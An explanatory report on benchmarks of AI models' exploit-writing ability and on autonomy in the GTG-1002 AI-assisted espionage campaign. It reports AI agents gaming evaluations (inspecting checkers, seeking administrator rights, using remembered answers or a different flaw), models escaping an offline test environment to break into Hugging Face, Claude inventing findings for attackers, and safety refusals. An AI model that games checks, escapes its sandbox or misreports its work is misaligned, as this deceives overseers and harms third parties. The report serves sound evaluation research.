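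*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, whose source code is public. The flaws came from a Google programme that pays researchers for working kernel exploits, so all of them were known to be exploitable. The agent received the patch, the older source code and a virtual machine, with no internet access. It only had to crash the kernel. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, it succeeded on 56 flaws, at an average of $4.02 and 19 minutes per flaw, including the failures. A second run succeeded on 52. Together the two runs succeeded on 63 different flaws, and further runs added only one more.

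Programmers usually attach a short note to a patch to explain the change. When Pu and colleagues removed these notes and left the code changes, successes dropped from 56 to 39. Eight of the notes gave steps for triggering the flaw, 79 mentioned that there was a flaw, and 13 did not mention it. Removing the notes made no difference to the success rate for those 13. Two studies that both start "from the patch" may therefore give their systems quite different amounts of help.

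A patch can also be misleading. In one case, the note and the code change both mentioned one kind of object in the kernel's memory, but the flaw corrupted a related kind. The agent worked on the wrong object and failed in every version of the experiment.

Newer work has extended these results to a model that anyone can download, so restricting access to the leading models would not prevent such attacks. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM 5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026. They report that it could turn Firefox fixes into working attacks with $1,000 of computing, and that it compromised six recent releases. The victim only had to load a web page for the attacker to be able to read the computer's files and steal saved passwords.

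### Why a patched flaw is still a realistic target

Tests on patched flaws are still relevant to real attacks because fixes can take a long time to reach users. For the Firefox flaws in Xiao and colleagues' study, the fix was typically public for 19 days before the release that contained it, so even careful users had no update to install during that time. On Windows, Microsoft's automatic update service for organisations typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of their devices, and doesn't force a restart until day 11. Fixes for medical devices and industrial equipment often take much longer.

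Real attackers take advantage of this. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's threat-intelligence group recorded 127 exploited vulnerabilities in 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, a rise from about 10.6 a month to 17.6. Zero-days rose from eight a month to 11, accounting for about three of the seven extra flaws each month, and N-days account for the other four. Google's researchers think it possible that attackers are using AI to analyse patches and disclosures, but the counts alone cannot show that. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) provided more direct evidence in November, reporting that Google had found an AI framework designed for this purpose.

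Using a patched flaw is a good way to test whether a system could attack the many machines that are behind on their updates, but it gives little evidence of whether the system can discover new flaws.

### Answers the system may already have

The drawback of testing models on patched flaws is that a model may remember a published answer or look it up. CAISI uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where a model gains access to information that improperly reveals the answer.

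Whether a system should have a piece of information depends on what the test is for. Attackers can look up public exploits, so a test of what they can do with an agent might reasonably allow it. In a test of whether a model can write exploits, looking one up invalidates the result.

Estimates of how often models cheat vary widely. CAISI found contamination that led to a solution in 0.3% of its logs from Cybench, a set of hacking-contest problems, and treats that as a minimum. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports 2026 rates from the UK's AI Security Institute that range from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The UK rates cover several kinds of cheating, such as searching for answers online, guessing and attacking the test's own infrastructure. They are not directly comparable with CAISI's figure, which covers only contamination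 that led to a solution.

Agents can also cheat without the web. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes a benchmark of coding agents in which some strong early scores, especially for Claude Opus 4.8, were inflated because some agents had found answers left in their workspace and others had recalled the real project's patch from training. Compagna's company, Endor Labs, ran the benchmark, which did not test exploitation, but a model that remembers a patch could also use it in an exploit test.

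Pu and colleagues' agent succeeded on 34 of 58 flaws from before its model's training data ended (58.6%) and 22 of 42 from after (52.4%). They concluded that the date made no significant difference. With so few flaws, though, the true gap could be as large as about 25 percentage points without the comparison reliably detecting it. The agent still succeeded on more than half of the newer flaws, so memory of the training data cannot explain most of its successes. Xiao and colleagues avoided the problem in their Windows experiment by using only flaws from after every model's training data ended.

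Nobody had published answers for the 2,849 smart contracts, so the models had none to remember or look up. The two flaws the models found there are therefore stronger evidence of discovery than any two of the 207 contracts they exploited in the main test.

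## What counted as success: from a crash to control

OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on CyberGym, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. In the main test of ExploitBench, the same model did not gain full control through any of 41 flaws. The scores differ so much mainly because CyberGym counts a crash as a success, while ExploitBench gives full marks only to a system that runs its own code on the target. A news report could use the word "exploited" for either result.

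### Why so many tests settle for a crash

CyberGym contains 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects. The best early score was 20%, according to Lee and Brumley. By June 2026, GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work, had reached 85.6%, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had reached 83.8%.

Crashes are popular with test designers because they are plentiful and a computer can check them easily. Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously feeds unusual inputs to open-source programs and saves the ones that make them fail. It builds the programs with sanitizers, extra checks that stop a program at its first illegal use of memory. Sanitizers make flaws easy to spot, but they also prevent exploits because the program stops before an attacker can do anything else. Wang and colleagues therefore had to rebuild every program without sanitizers when they reused CyberGym's flaws for their own benchmark,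 ExploitGym.

CVE-Bench requires an agent to do something harmful, such as stealing a file, so Lee and Brumley are too sweeping when they complain that existing tests "treat a crash as exploitation success". Several people worked on both CyberGym and ExploitGym, and the ExploitGym paper lists CyberGym as a test that does not include exploitation. It is therefore a mistake to quote a CyberGym score as the share of flaws that a model could use in an attack.

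Testing only for crashes can also miss serious flaws. Some flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, make it produce wrong machine code without crashing. In one ExploitGym task, the input supplied to GPT-5.4 crashed only a debugging version of V8 and caused a harmless error message on the ordinary version. GPT-5.4 worked out the cause of the error and used it to take full control of the ordinary version, though with the mitigations off.

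A test also becomes less useful for comparing models once most of them score above 80%. Epoch AI notes that scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Claude Mythos Preview, which hid how much better Mythos Preview was at writing exploits.

### The steps from a crash to control

Lee and Brumley built ExploitBench to measure how far a model gets in exploiting a flaw. For each of 41 known flaws in V8, it checks for 16 capabilities, grouped into five tiers numbered from 5 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). The table shows what each tier lets an attacker do and, for four of the nine models, how many flaws the model reached that tier on in the main test. Tier 1 has two rows because the difference between its two capabilities matters for GPT-5.5.

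| Tier | What the attacker can do | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Make V8 run the faulty lines | 41 | 41 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | Trigger the flaw, for example by crashing V8 | 37 | 27 | 23 | 5 |
| 3 | Tamper with data inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 0 |
| 2 | Locate, read or change data outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Choose which instruction runs next | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
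| 1 | Run the attacker's own code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nearly all the models reached tier 5 because they had the patch, which shows where the faulty lines are. An attacker at this tier has gained nothing yet. At tier 4, the attacker can crash a web page.

V8's sandbox is an isolated area of memory that holds a page's JavaScript objects. At tier 3, an attacker can read and change memory inside the sandbox in ways that JavaScript forbids, but cannot reach the rest of the program. At tier 2, the attacker can find out where the program's contents are in memory, which defeats address randomization, and can read or change any of the program's memory. At tier 1, the attacker controls what the program does, which Cheng and colleagues compare to taking control of an entire browser tab.

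ExploitBench leaves V8's standard mitigations on, but it runs V8 by itself rather than inside Chrome, which puts a further sandbox around each tab. An attacker would usually need another exploit to take control of the rest of the computer. ExploitBench also leaves out the work of turning a demonstration into a usable attack, such as evading security software or attacking a victim without knowing their exact version of V8.

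### How far the models got

Each model had three runs at each flaw, with up to 300 turns per run. A turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. A flaw counted as a success if any of the three runs succeeded, so the scores are a form of pass@3.

Mythos Preview ran its own code with 18 of the 41 flaws. Its runs cost $204 each on average, so the whole test cost about

41 × 3 × $204 ≈ $25,100,

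or roughly $1,400 for each flaw it exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws against the version of V8 in use.

Lee and Brumley then repeated the test with coaching. Their harness reminded the model to submit its partial work, warned it when its turns were running low, and asked it to continue if it stopped early. Mythos Preview exploited 16 flaws this way. Cheng and colleagues report that it exploited 21 when they combined both sets of runs. It must therefore have exploited 18 + 16 − 21 = 13 flaws in both sets, five only without coaching and three only with it. The coaching made little difference overall, and several of the successes probably depended on luck. (Mythos Preview also reached tier 2 on 21 flaws in the main test, but that is a separate count.)

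The eight models available to the public mostly stopped at tiers 4 and 3. GPT-5.5 was the only one to get past the sandbox, and it did so on two of the 41 flaws, or about 5%. Bugcrowd, a security company where Brumley also works, says GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox about 50% of the time, but that cannot be the rate for the whole benchmark.

The public models did best on flaws in which V8's WebAssembly code mistakes one type of data for another, since that part of V8 is fairly small and self-contained. Mythos Preview's results depended much less on the kind of flaw, and only six of its 18 exploits used flaws of this kind.

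### Zero, one or two exploits for GPT-5.5

The published count of GPT-5.5's complete exploits on ExploitBench is either zero or one, depending on the test setup. In the main test, the model completed none, although on one flaw it gained every capability except running its own code. Lee and Brumley also ran it in Codex, OpenAI's harness for its own models, where it completed the exploit for that flaw. The Codex runs cost about $10 each, compared with $51 in the main test.

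A week after the paper appeared, Cheng and colleagues wrote that only one other model on the benchmark's leaderboard had managed to run its own code. It did so with two flaws, and only in a company's own harness. Bugcrowd also reports two for GPT-5.5. Neither source explains the second exploit, but the most likely reason is that the leaderboard included a run from after the paper was finished. The three numbers can all be correct, but zero is the right one for comparing models without a harness.

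### ExploitGym

ExploitGym, which also came out in May 2026, covers far more software. Wang and colleagues collected 898 flaws, of which 520 are in ordinary programs such as video converters, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent then has two hours and one attempt to run unauthorized code and use it to fetch a secret string, called a flag.

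In the main test, the mitigations were off. The researchers then switched them on and reran the tasks that each model had solved. The table shows how many tasks the two best models solved with the mitigations off and with them on.

| Target | Flaws | Mythos Preview, mitigations off | Mythos Preview, mitigations on | GPT-5.5, mitigations off | GPT-5.5, mitigations on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
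| V8 | 185 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| Total | 898 | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

With mitigations off, Mythos Preview solved 17.5% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 13.4%. GPT-5.4 solved 54 tasks, and none of the other four models solved more than 15. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on the kernel, which the researchers consider the hardest target because many programs share its memory and a failed attempt gives little feedback.

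V8 was about as hard as ordinary programs for Mythos Preview, which solved 38 of 185 tasks on V8 (20.5%) and 107 of 520 on ordinary programs (20.6%). GPT-5.5 solved a slightly higher share on V8. Wang and colleagues call V8 substantially harder. The models did solve fewer tasks on V8, but the benchmark has nearly three times as many tasks on ordinary programs.

These scores count only exploits that used the assigned flaw. If any flaw counts, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 210, which shrinks the gap between them from 37 tasks to 16. The lower scores are more useful for judging how dangerous a particular flaw is, and the higher ones for judging whether an agent could break into a program by any route, since attackers don't care which flaw they use.

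The failures are harder to interpret. Nobody knows how many of the 898 flaws are exploitable, so a perfect score may be impossible. The models' runs, including some that lasted six hours, together solved 239 tasks, so at least that many were possible. Some failures had nothing to do with skill. Claude Opus 4.7 often gave up early after deciding that a flaw was not exploitable, and GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds. The time limit cut off Mythos Preview on 24% of tasks and GPT-5.5 on 36%.

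The companies had also switched off their safety filters for the test. When the researchers turned OpenAI's standard filters back on and used the ordinary prompt, the filters blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5, usually before the model had used any tools. ExploitGym therefore measures what a model can do for someone with special access or a way around the filters, not what it would have done for an ordinary customer at the time.

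### What the mitigations stopped

The mitigations were defences that most computers already have, such as randomized memory addresses and, for V8, the sandbox. Switching them on cut Mythos Preview's successes from 157 to 45, GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21, and GPT-5.4's from 54 to 3. The other models' successes fell to zero.

Part of the fall may be luck. The researchers reran only tasks that a model had already solved, and they do not report rerunning those tasks with the mitigations still off. A model that solves a task two times in three will fail a third of its reruns even if nothing changes. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two of its three runs on the flaws it exploited. If it was equally consistent on ExploitGym, a rerun without mitigations would have produced

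157 × 2/3 ≈ 105

successes. The mitigations would then have reduced the number from about 105 to 45, stopping a little over half of the exploits rather than nearly three-quarters.

The 45 may also be slightly too low as a score for the whole benchmark, because the researchers did not try the mitigations on tasks that the model had failed, and some of those failures must have been bad luck too.

Even so, the mitigations clearly stopped many exploits, though not all. They also widened the relative gap between the models. In the main test, with mitigations off, Mythos Preview solved about 1.3 times as many tasks as GPT-5.5. With them on, it solved more than twice as many.

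### Two scores for the same model on the same engine

Mythos Preview exploited 38 of 185 V8 flaws (20.5%) in ExploitGym and 18 of 41 (43.9%) in ExploitBench. Its success rate was more than twice as high in ExploitBench, even though that benchmark left the mitigations on. The difference in defences can't explain this result, but the benchmarks also differ in almost every other way.

| | ExploitGym's V8 tasks | ExploitBench |
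|---|---|---|
| Source of the flaws | Google's automatic bug-finding and people's reports | A public tracker of V8 exploits |
| Starting information | Description and triggering input | Description and patch |
| Limit | Two hours | 300 turns |
| Attempts | One | Best of three |
| Mitigations | Off | On |
| Must use the assigned flaw | Yes | Not enforced |

Adjusting for some of these differences, so that both tests allow one attempt and have mitigations on, widens the gap in success rates from about two to one to roughly three to one. In ExploitBench, Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two of three runs on the flaws it exploited, so a single run at each flaw would have produced about 12 exploits, or 29%. In ExploitGym, switching on the mitigations left 17 exploits out of 185, or 9%.

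The choice of flaws probably explains much of the remaining difference. Flaws listed in a tracker of exploits are more likely to be exploitable than flaws that an automatic tool has only shown to cause an error. Wang and colleagues found that models did better on V8 flaws reported by people than on those found by Google's tool, and people tend to report more serious flaws.

The starting information has an uncertain effect, since a triggering input and a patch save the agent different parts of the work.

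Results also depend on the time or turns a model is allowed. In ExploitBench runs that got past the sandbox, Mythos Preview took about 125 minutes on average to get that far, so a two-hour limit would have ended many of those runs before they produced an exploit. Lee and Brumley chose to limit turns because time also depends on how fast a company's computers respond. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed about the same number of turns to reach the faulty code, 144 and 137 on average, but Gemini took nearly four hours and Sonnet only 33 minutes. A turn limit is also biased, because it doesn't account for how much a model thinks in each turn.

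Each benchmark is therefore more useful for comparing models under its own rules. Neither percentage is a general rate at which Mythos Preview exploits V8 flaws.

### Automatic checks and model judges

Agents sometimes try to get credit without doing the task, so a benchmark also has to check how they succeeded. ExploitBench does this automatically. To test whether an exploit can read memory outside the sandbox, for example, the checker puts a random number there, which the exploit must return. To test whether the exploit can run code, the checker requires it to make a change that JavaScript cannot make, using a random value that was not available in advance. The exploit must pass in three rounds with different memory layouts. These checks give the same verdict every time and do not depend on the model's description of its work.

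Lee and Brumley first had to close loopholes. In early versions, an agent could read the checker's secrets from a file or fake a crash by making the program exit with the right error code. In the main test, they found 19 cases of agents trying to inspect the checker or gain administrator rights and two of agents trying to write files in forbidden locations, but none of these attempts earned credit.

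Strict checks can also reject real successes. ExploitBench gives no credit to an exploit that works two times out of three, though that might be reliable enough for an attacker. Its test for code execution accepts only one kind of final action and would need redesigning for any program other than V8. ExploitGym's flag check is simpler and works for all three kinds of target.

However, a flag does not show which flaw the agent used, so ExploitGym also has an AI judge read the record of each run that captures one. In a sample of 58 runs, the judge built on Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed with human experts on two, and a second judge, built on GPT-5.5, disagreed with them on none. Both judges then assessed 313 flag captures by five of the seven models. They agreed on 294, and people decided the other 19. Only the Claude judge assessed Mythos Preview, so that model's total of 157 was checked less than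 GPT-5.5's total of 120.

Lee and Brumley argue that their automatic checks make this extra step unnecessary, but a later result suggests otherwise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an ExploitBench task in which the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different V8 flaw from memory and used that one to take control. The automatic check could confirm that the model was running its own code, but not that it had solved the assigned task. ExploitGym's judge is meant to reject such runs.

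Checking the cause of a crash automatically is difficult too. SEC-bench Pro, a benchmark of 183 flaws in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox, automatically checks whether a crash comes from the intended flaw. OpenAI found that this checker made too many mistakes and added an agent that reads the run and tests whether repairing the relevant code stops the crash. It seems best to combine methods like this, using an automatic test for what the exploit did and a judge for how it did it.

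Test environments can also fail to isolate the models being tested. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models in an ExploitGym evaluation in July 2026 gained internet access that their test environment was supposed to block, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The updated ExploitGym keeps its environment offline throughout and no longer lets agents install software during a run.

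Published accounts can disagree about who ran a test and how. Lee and Brumley write that they conducted all of ExploitBench's experiments themselves and that Anthropic only provided credits for using its models. Cheng and colleagues, who work with Anthropic, write that the company ran all the Claude models and sent the transcripts to the researchers, who verified them. Accounts of ExploitGym also differ. Cheng and colleagues write that all models had identical prompts, while Wang and colleagues say that Mythos Preview had an additional file of instructions. Neither disagreement is a reason to reject the results, since the researchers could check the exploits afterwards, but the extra instructions may have helped Mythos Preview somewhat.

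### The newest scores

The scores from May 2026 are already out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September announcement of that model, includes the following results.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | V8 flaws from June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% | 5.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | 30.4% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 28.4% | – |
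| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% | – |

The comparison predates GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, so the best current models may score higher. OpenAI lists the two Mythos scores under Fable, the same model with more safeguards.

GPT-6 Astra's score of 100% means it used each of the 41 flaws to run its own code. OpenAI gave the model five attempts at each flaw and awarded full marks if any attempt succeeded. Otherwise, the score for that flaw was the share of 16 capabilities that the model showed across its attempts. Running code is one of the 16, so a model cannot get full marks on a flaw without doing so.

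A lower percentage is harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol's 78.5% includes partial credit, so it is not the share of flaws the model exploited. Epoch AI explains that the score is also not directly comparable with the public leaderboard, which averages over runs. On that leaderboard, Lee and Brumley gave Mythos Preview 9.55 out of 16 in May, or about 60%, for runs without coaching. Pooling five attempts would have raised that figure.

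OpenAI warns that the 100% score may be inflated, because the model may have learned about these old flaws in training. It built the test in the last column from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after GPT-6 Astra's training data ended, and the model's score fell to 39.0%. Memory may explain some of the drop, but the new test also requires the model to use the assigned flaw, includes official releases of Chrome, and may contain flaws that can't be exploited. GPT-6 Astra also found and used two zero-days during this test, which it could not have done from memory alone.

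GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.5% on the new flaws is misleading for another reason. OpenAI blames the 300-turn limit and says the model scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. GPT-6 Astra's 39.0% is about seven times the lower score and about 3.4 times the higher one, which is still a large lead.

The rules behind the ExploitGym scores have also changed since May. The updated benchmark has 869 tasks, and OpenAI removed the time limit for its own models, though it says this had little effect. GPT-6 Astra's 42.4% is about 368 tasks, far more than the 239 that all the models together solved in the original experiments, so many of the flaws that no model exploited in May were exploitable.

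Models have not improved at finding flaws and exploiting them at the same rate. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 was better than its predecessor at finding flaws but substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 scores far higher than Opus 5 on both ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

Old flaws have nearly stopped being useful as a test, so evaluators have turned to current software. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any of the seven in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

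OpenAI's experts asked GPT-6 Astra to find new flaws in a widely used browser and use them to take control of the computer. After 29 hours it had a working chain of exploits, but the experts discovered that their copy of the browser lacked some of the mitigations in the official release. They asked the model to adapt its exploit to that release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

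## How much was done without people

In OpenAI's browser test, GPT-6 Astra wrote the exploits, but people picked the target, found a mistake in the setup and sent the model back to work. Two people could agree on these facts and still disagree about whether the model worked autonomously.

### Automation and autonomy

An autonomous system chooses its own steps and changes them in response to the results, as an agent does when it reads an error message and tries another approach. A script that tries all 100 inputs to the lucky-number program also runs without help, but it is only automated, because its author fixed every step in advance. Evidence that nobody intervened is therefore not enough to show that a system is autonomous.

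*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) draws a similar line between automated and autonomous systems. Mayoral-Vilches, a roboticist, compares automated tools to a factory robot that makes the same weld thousands of times. An autonomous system has to cope with situations its designers never programmed it for. The boundary is blurry in practice, since even a scanner may choose its next test based on the last reply, but the scanner's makers programmed those reactions in advance. To tell which kind a system is, a tester can give it a situation its makers did not foresee.

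The paper mainly criticizes companies for selling automated tools as autonomous ones, because buyers may then stop checking the results just when they need to. Its main example is XBOW, an AI system that reached the top of a leaderboard at HackerOne, a service through which outsiders report security flaws to companies. XBOW's makers called it "fully autonomous", but their own security team reviewed its reports before submitting them, to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools.

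Mayoral-Vilches takes the review as a sign that XBOW's 1,060 findings needed a human check. They may have, but the rules require the review, so it would take place even if every finding were correct. The paper does not give the number of reports the reviewers rejected, which would be more useful to know. Mayoral-Vilches also works on CAI, another AI hacking system, and so has some stake in how people describe XBOW.

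### Scales of autonomy

The same paper proposes a six-level scale, adapted from the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars.

| Level | Name | What the system does by itself | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No tools | Nothing | None in practice |
| 1 | Manual | Nothing, though its tools carry out a person's commands | Metasploit |
| 2 | LLM-assisted | Plans | PentestGPT |
| 3 | Semi-automated | Plans, scans and exploits | AutoPT, VulnBot |
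| 4 | Cybersecurity AIs | Plans, scans, exploits and fixes | CAI |
| 5 | Autonomous | All of these, in all conditions, with no human intervention | None |

*CAI Fluency* (2025) repeats these levels and also makes "intelligent adaptation" the mark of autonomy.

The scale suits defenders better than attackers, because a system moves from Level 3 to Level 4 mainly by fixing the flaws it finds, which an attacker has no reason to do. A system that stole from thirty companies without human help would therefore stay at Level 3 if judged by the list of tasks.

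The scale also combines the range of jobs a system can do with how closely people supervise it, and the two don't always go together. Mayoral-Vilches writes that a required human click limits a system to Level 3, and that any point at which a person can veto the system rules out Level 5. Yet CAI, the example for Level 4, has a human supervisor overseeing its choices. Perhaps a supervisor who may step in is different from a click that the system has to wait for, but Mayoral-Vilches does not explain this.

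*Cyber Autonomy* (2020) proposes an older scale, with four phases of maturity on the way to full autonomy, and describes the security industry's turn to automation as the first leap towards it. Mayoral-Vilches, by contrast, argues that automation and autonomy differ in kind, so more automation does not by itself bring a system closer to autonomy.

The two works also imply different judgments of the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016, in which machines found, exploited and patched flaws for nine hours with no people involved. *Cyber Autonomy* considers the contest proof that cyber autonomy is feasible. The machines did all four jobs, but only on DECREE, the simplified operating system built for the contest, so they would reach Level 4 at most on the six-level scale. If their methods count as procedures that their makers wrote in advance, the machines were not autonomous at all.

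Shoshitaishvili and colleagues distinguish three roles: deciding what to do next, doing it, and judging the results. Saying who filled each role is more informative than giving a level of autonomy. In XBOW's case, the machine filled the first two and shared the third with people. Who fills each role can also change from one stage of a break-in to the next, which a single number for the whole operation can't show.

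### The group called GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, its coding agent, and attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed the other 10 to 20% of the effort.

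The attackers had built a harness that connected Claude to ordinary security-testing tools and split the work among several copies of the model. They also kept several approval points, where the system waited for a person's decision. The table follows Anthropic's account of each stage.

| Stage | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Chose them |
| Surveying a target's systems | Nearly everything, on several targets at once | Gave general direction |
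| Finding a flaw and writing an exploit | Found it, wrote the exploit and tested it | Approved the attack |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and keys and tried them on other machines | Reviewed them and authorised access to sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by value | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | Everything | Used the records to hand work over |

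In several of these stages, the AI worked for hours with nobody directing it. But the operation as a whole was not autonomous, because people chose where it started and decided whether it could move from one stage to the next. It is therefore accurate to say that the AI surveyed the network autonomously, but not that it carried out the attack autonomously.

It is also unclear how much of the apparent autonomy came from the model. Anthropic describes Claude as the part that broke complex attacks into small tasks. But it also describes Claude as an "execution engine" inside the attackers' larger system, whose own logic tracked the attack and moved it from phase to phase. If that logic followed fixed rules, some of the apparent autonomy was automation that people had programmed.

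The operation peaked at several requests a second, which shows that nobody was typing each command. Anthropic argues that this pace proves the model was working autonomously, but a simple script can send requests just as fast, so speed is no evidence that the system was choosing its steps.

### One operation, several percentages

Anthropic gives a worked example in which the AI surveys a target, finds a flaw, writes an exploit, breaks in and looks around. The AI's part takes one to four hours. A person spends two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. The human share of the time is smallest if the shortest review goes with the longest machine run:

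2 ÷ (240 + 2) ≈ 0.8%

It is largest the other way round:

10 ÷ (60 + 10) ≈ 14.3%

Long runs probably need long reviews, in which case the human share of the total time would be 3 or 4%. A second example, copying a database, involves two to six hours of machine work and five to twenty minutes of human work. Its range is almost the same, from 1.4% to 14.3%.

Counting steps gives a different answer. The first example lists 14 steps for the AI and two for the person, so the person took 12.5% of them. The second lists nine for the AI and two for the person, or 18%. Both shares fall within Anthropic's range of 10 to 20%, but they depend on how finely the writer divides the work. "Scans target infrastructure" is listed as one step but may involve thousands of requests. If each request counted as a step, an hour's work at two requests a second would be 7,200 steps, and two human actions would be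 about 0.03% of the total.

Counting human decisions gives the opposite impression. In another passage, quoted in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Anthropic said that a campaign needed people at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points".

| What is counted, in the first example unless stated | Human share |
|---|---|
| Time | 1 to 14% |
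| Listed steps | 12.5% |
| Requests, at two a second for an hour | 0.03% |
| Critical decisions, per campaign | 100% |

Even the last row depends on what counts as a decision. If every choice of which service to probe next counts as one, the AI made nearly all the decisions.

Anthropic says it based its 80 to 90% figure on the pace, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, but it gives no formula. The figure is best read as an estimate of how much of the work the AI did. It doesn't show who was in control, and the headline "90% autonomous" confuses control with share of the work.

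The share of time is still useful for estimating how many people an attacker needs. Suppose all 30 targets had reached the stage in the first example. The machine would have worked for 30 to 120 hours, while the reviews would have taken one person one to five hours in total. At that rate, a small team could cover many targets even if a person approved every attack.

These times leave out the work of building the harness and choosing the targets. They may also leave out much of the checking. Anthropic reports that Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. For example, it claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results carefully, which would be hard to do in two minutes.

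People may require a machine to get approval because they want to stay in control or because they can't trust it to go on alone. Only the second reason is evidence of the machine's limits. The machine's false reports suggest that this was the reason for at least some of GTG-1002's checks, and Anthropic calls those reports an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Nobody outside the group knows what would have happened if its operators had approved everything automatically.

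### The critics' case

Anthropic's account drew considerable disbelief. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* describes disagreement over how autonomous the operation was. Some critics doubted that the answer mattered much.

One objection was that the attackers used existing tools. They relied overwhelmingly on open-source software such as network scanners and password crackers, and the security researcher Kevin Beaumont told Ars Technica that they "aren't inventing something new here". The Ars Technica article compares AI's contribution to that of Metasploit, which was useful to hackers but, in many researchers' view, did not make them much more capable. Beaumont also expected defenders' existing alarms to mostly catch such tools, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met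 with doubt* (2025).

Few of the attacks succeeded, about one in six if "a handful" means five. Ars Technica asked what good it did to remove people from the work if so few attacks succeeded, and whether more traditional methods would have done better. The question is fair, but answering it requires knowing how often human teams break into similar targets. A low success rate is also little evidence about autonomy, because an attack can run without human help and still fail.

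The lack of published evidence is a more serious problem. Security companies that report an attack usually include indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can look for in their own systems. Anthropic published none, and it did not answer BleepingComputer's requests for technical details. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the report "marketing guff". Anthropic sells AI for defence and recommends this use in its report, but it also admits problems there that a pure advertisement would leave out, such as the invented results.

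The 90% figure is the AI's share of the work, not the share of requests that succeeded. A model could do 90% of the work in an operation and fail at most of it. Dan Tentler, of the security company Phobos Group, misread the figure when he questioned the story. He asked Ars Technica why the models would give attackers what they wanted 90% of the time when other users had so much trouble with them. Other people had also gotten such results. CyberScoop noted that researchers at New York University had already used a publicly available version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack.

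### Anthropic's argument and the later evidence

Anthropic had pointed out in its original report that the tools were ordinary, but unlike the critics, it took this to mean that hacking ability increasingly comes from the "orchestration of commodity resources" rather than from technical innovation. If attackers no longer need special tools or a large team to run many break-ins at once, more groups will be able to do it.

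This argument is persuasive, but it depends on how few people took part, and the public had only Anthropic's account of that. Whether the attack used new methods is a separate question from whether it needed fewer people, and Metasploit mostly left a person to choose each step. Most of GTG-1002's work would fall in the lower grades of exploit work, though Anthropic reports that the AI also wrote exploits tailored to particular flaws.

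In June 2026, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared GTG-1002 with other users whom Anthropic had banned. It covered 832 accounts linked to malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and counted how many of the techniques in a standard catalogue of attacks each account had used the AI for. The typical account used it for 16 techniques and GTG-1002 for 30, about as many as dozens of accounts rated medium risk. GTG-1002 still received the maximum risk score of 100, which Guru, Moix and Klein attribute to the way the group chained the techniques together.

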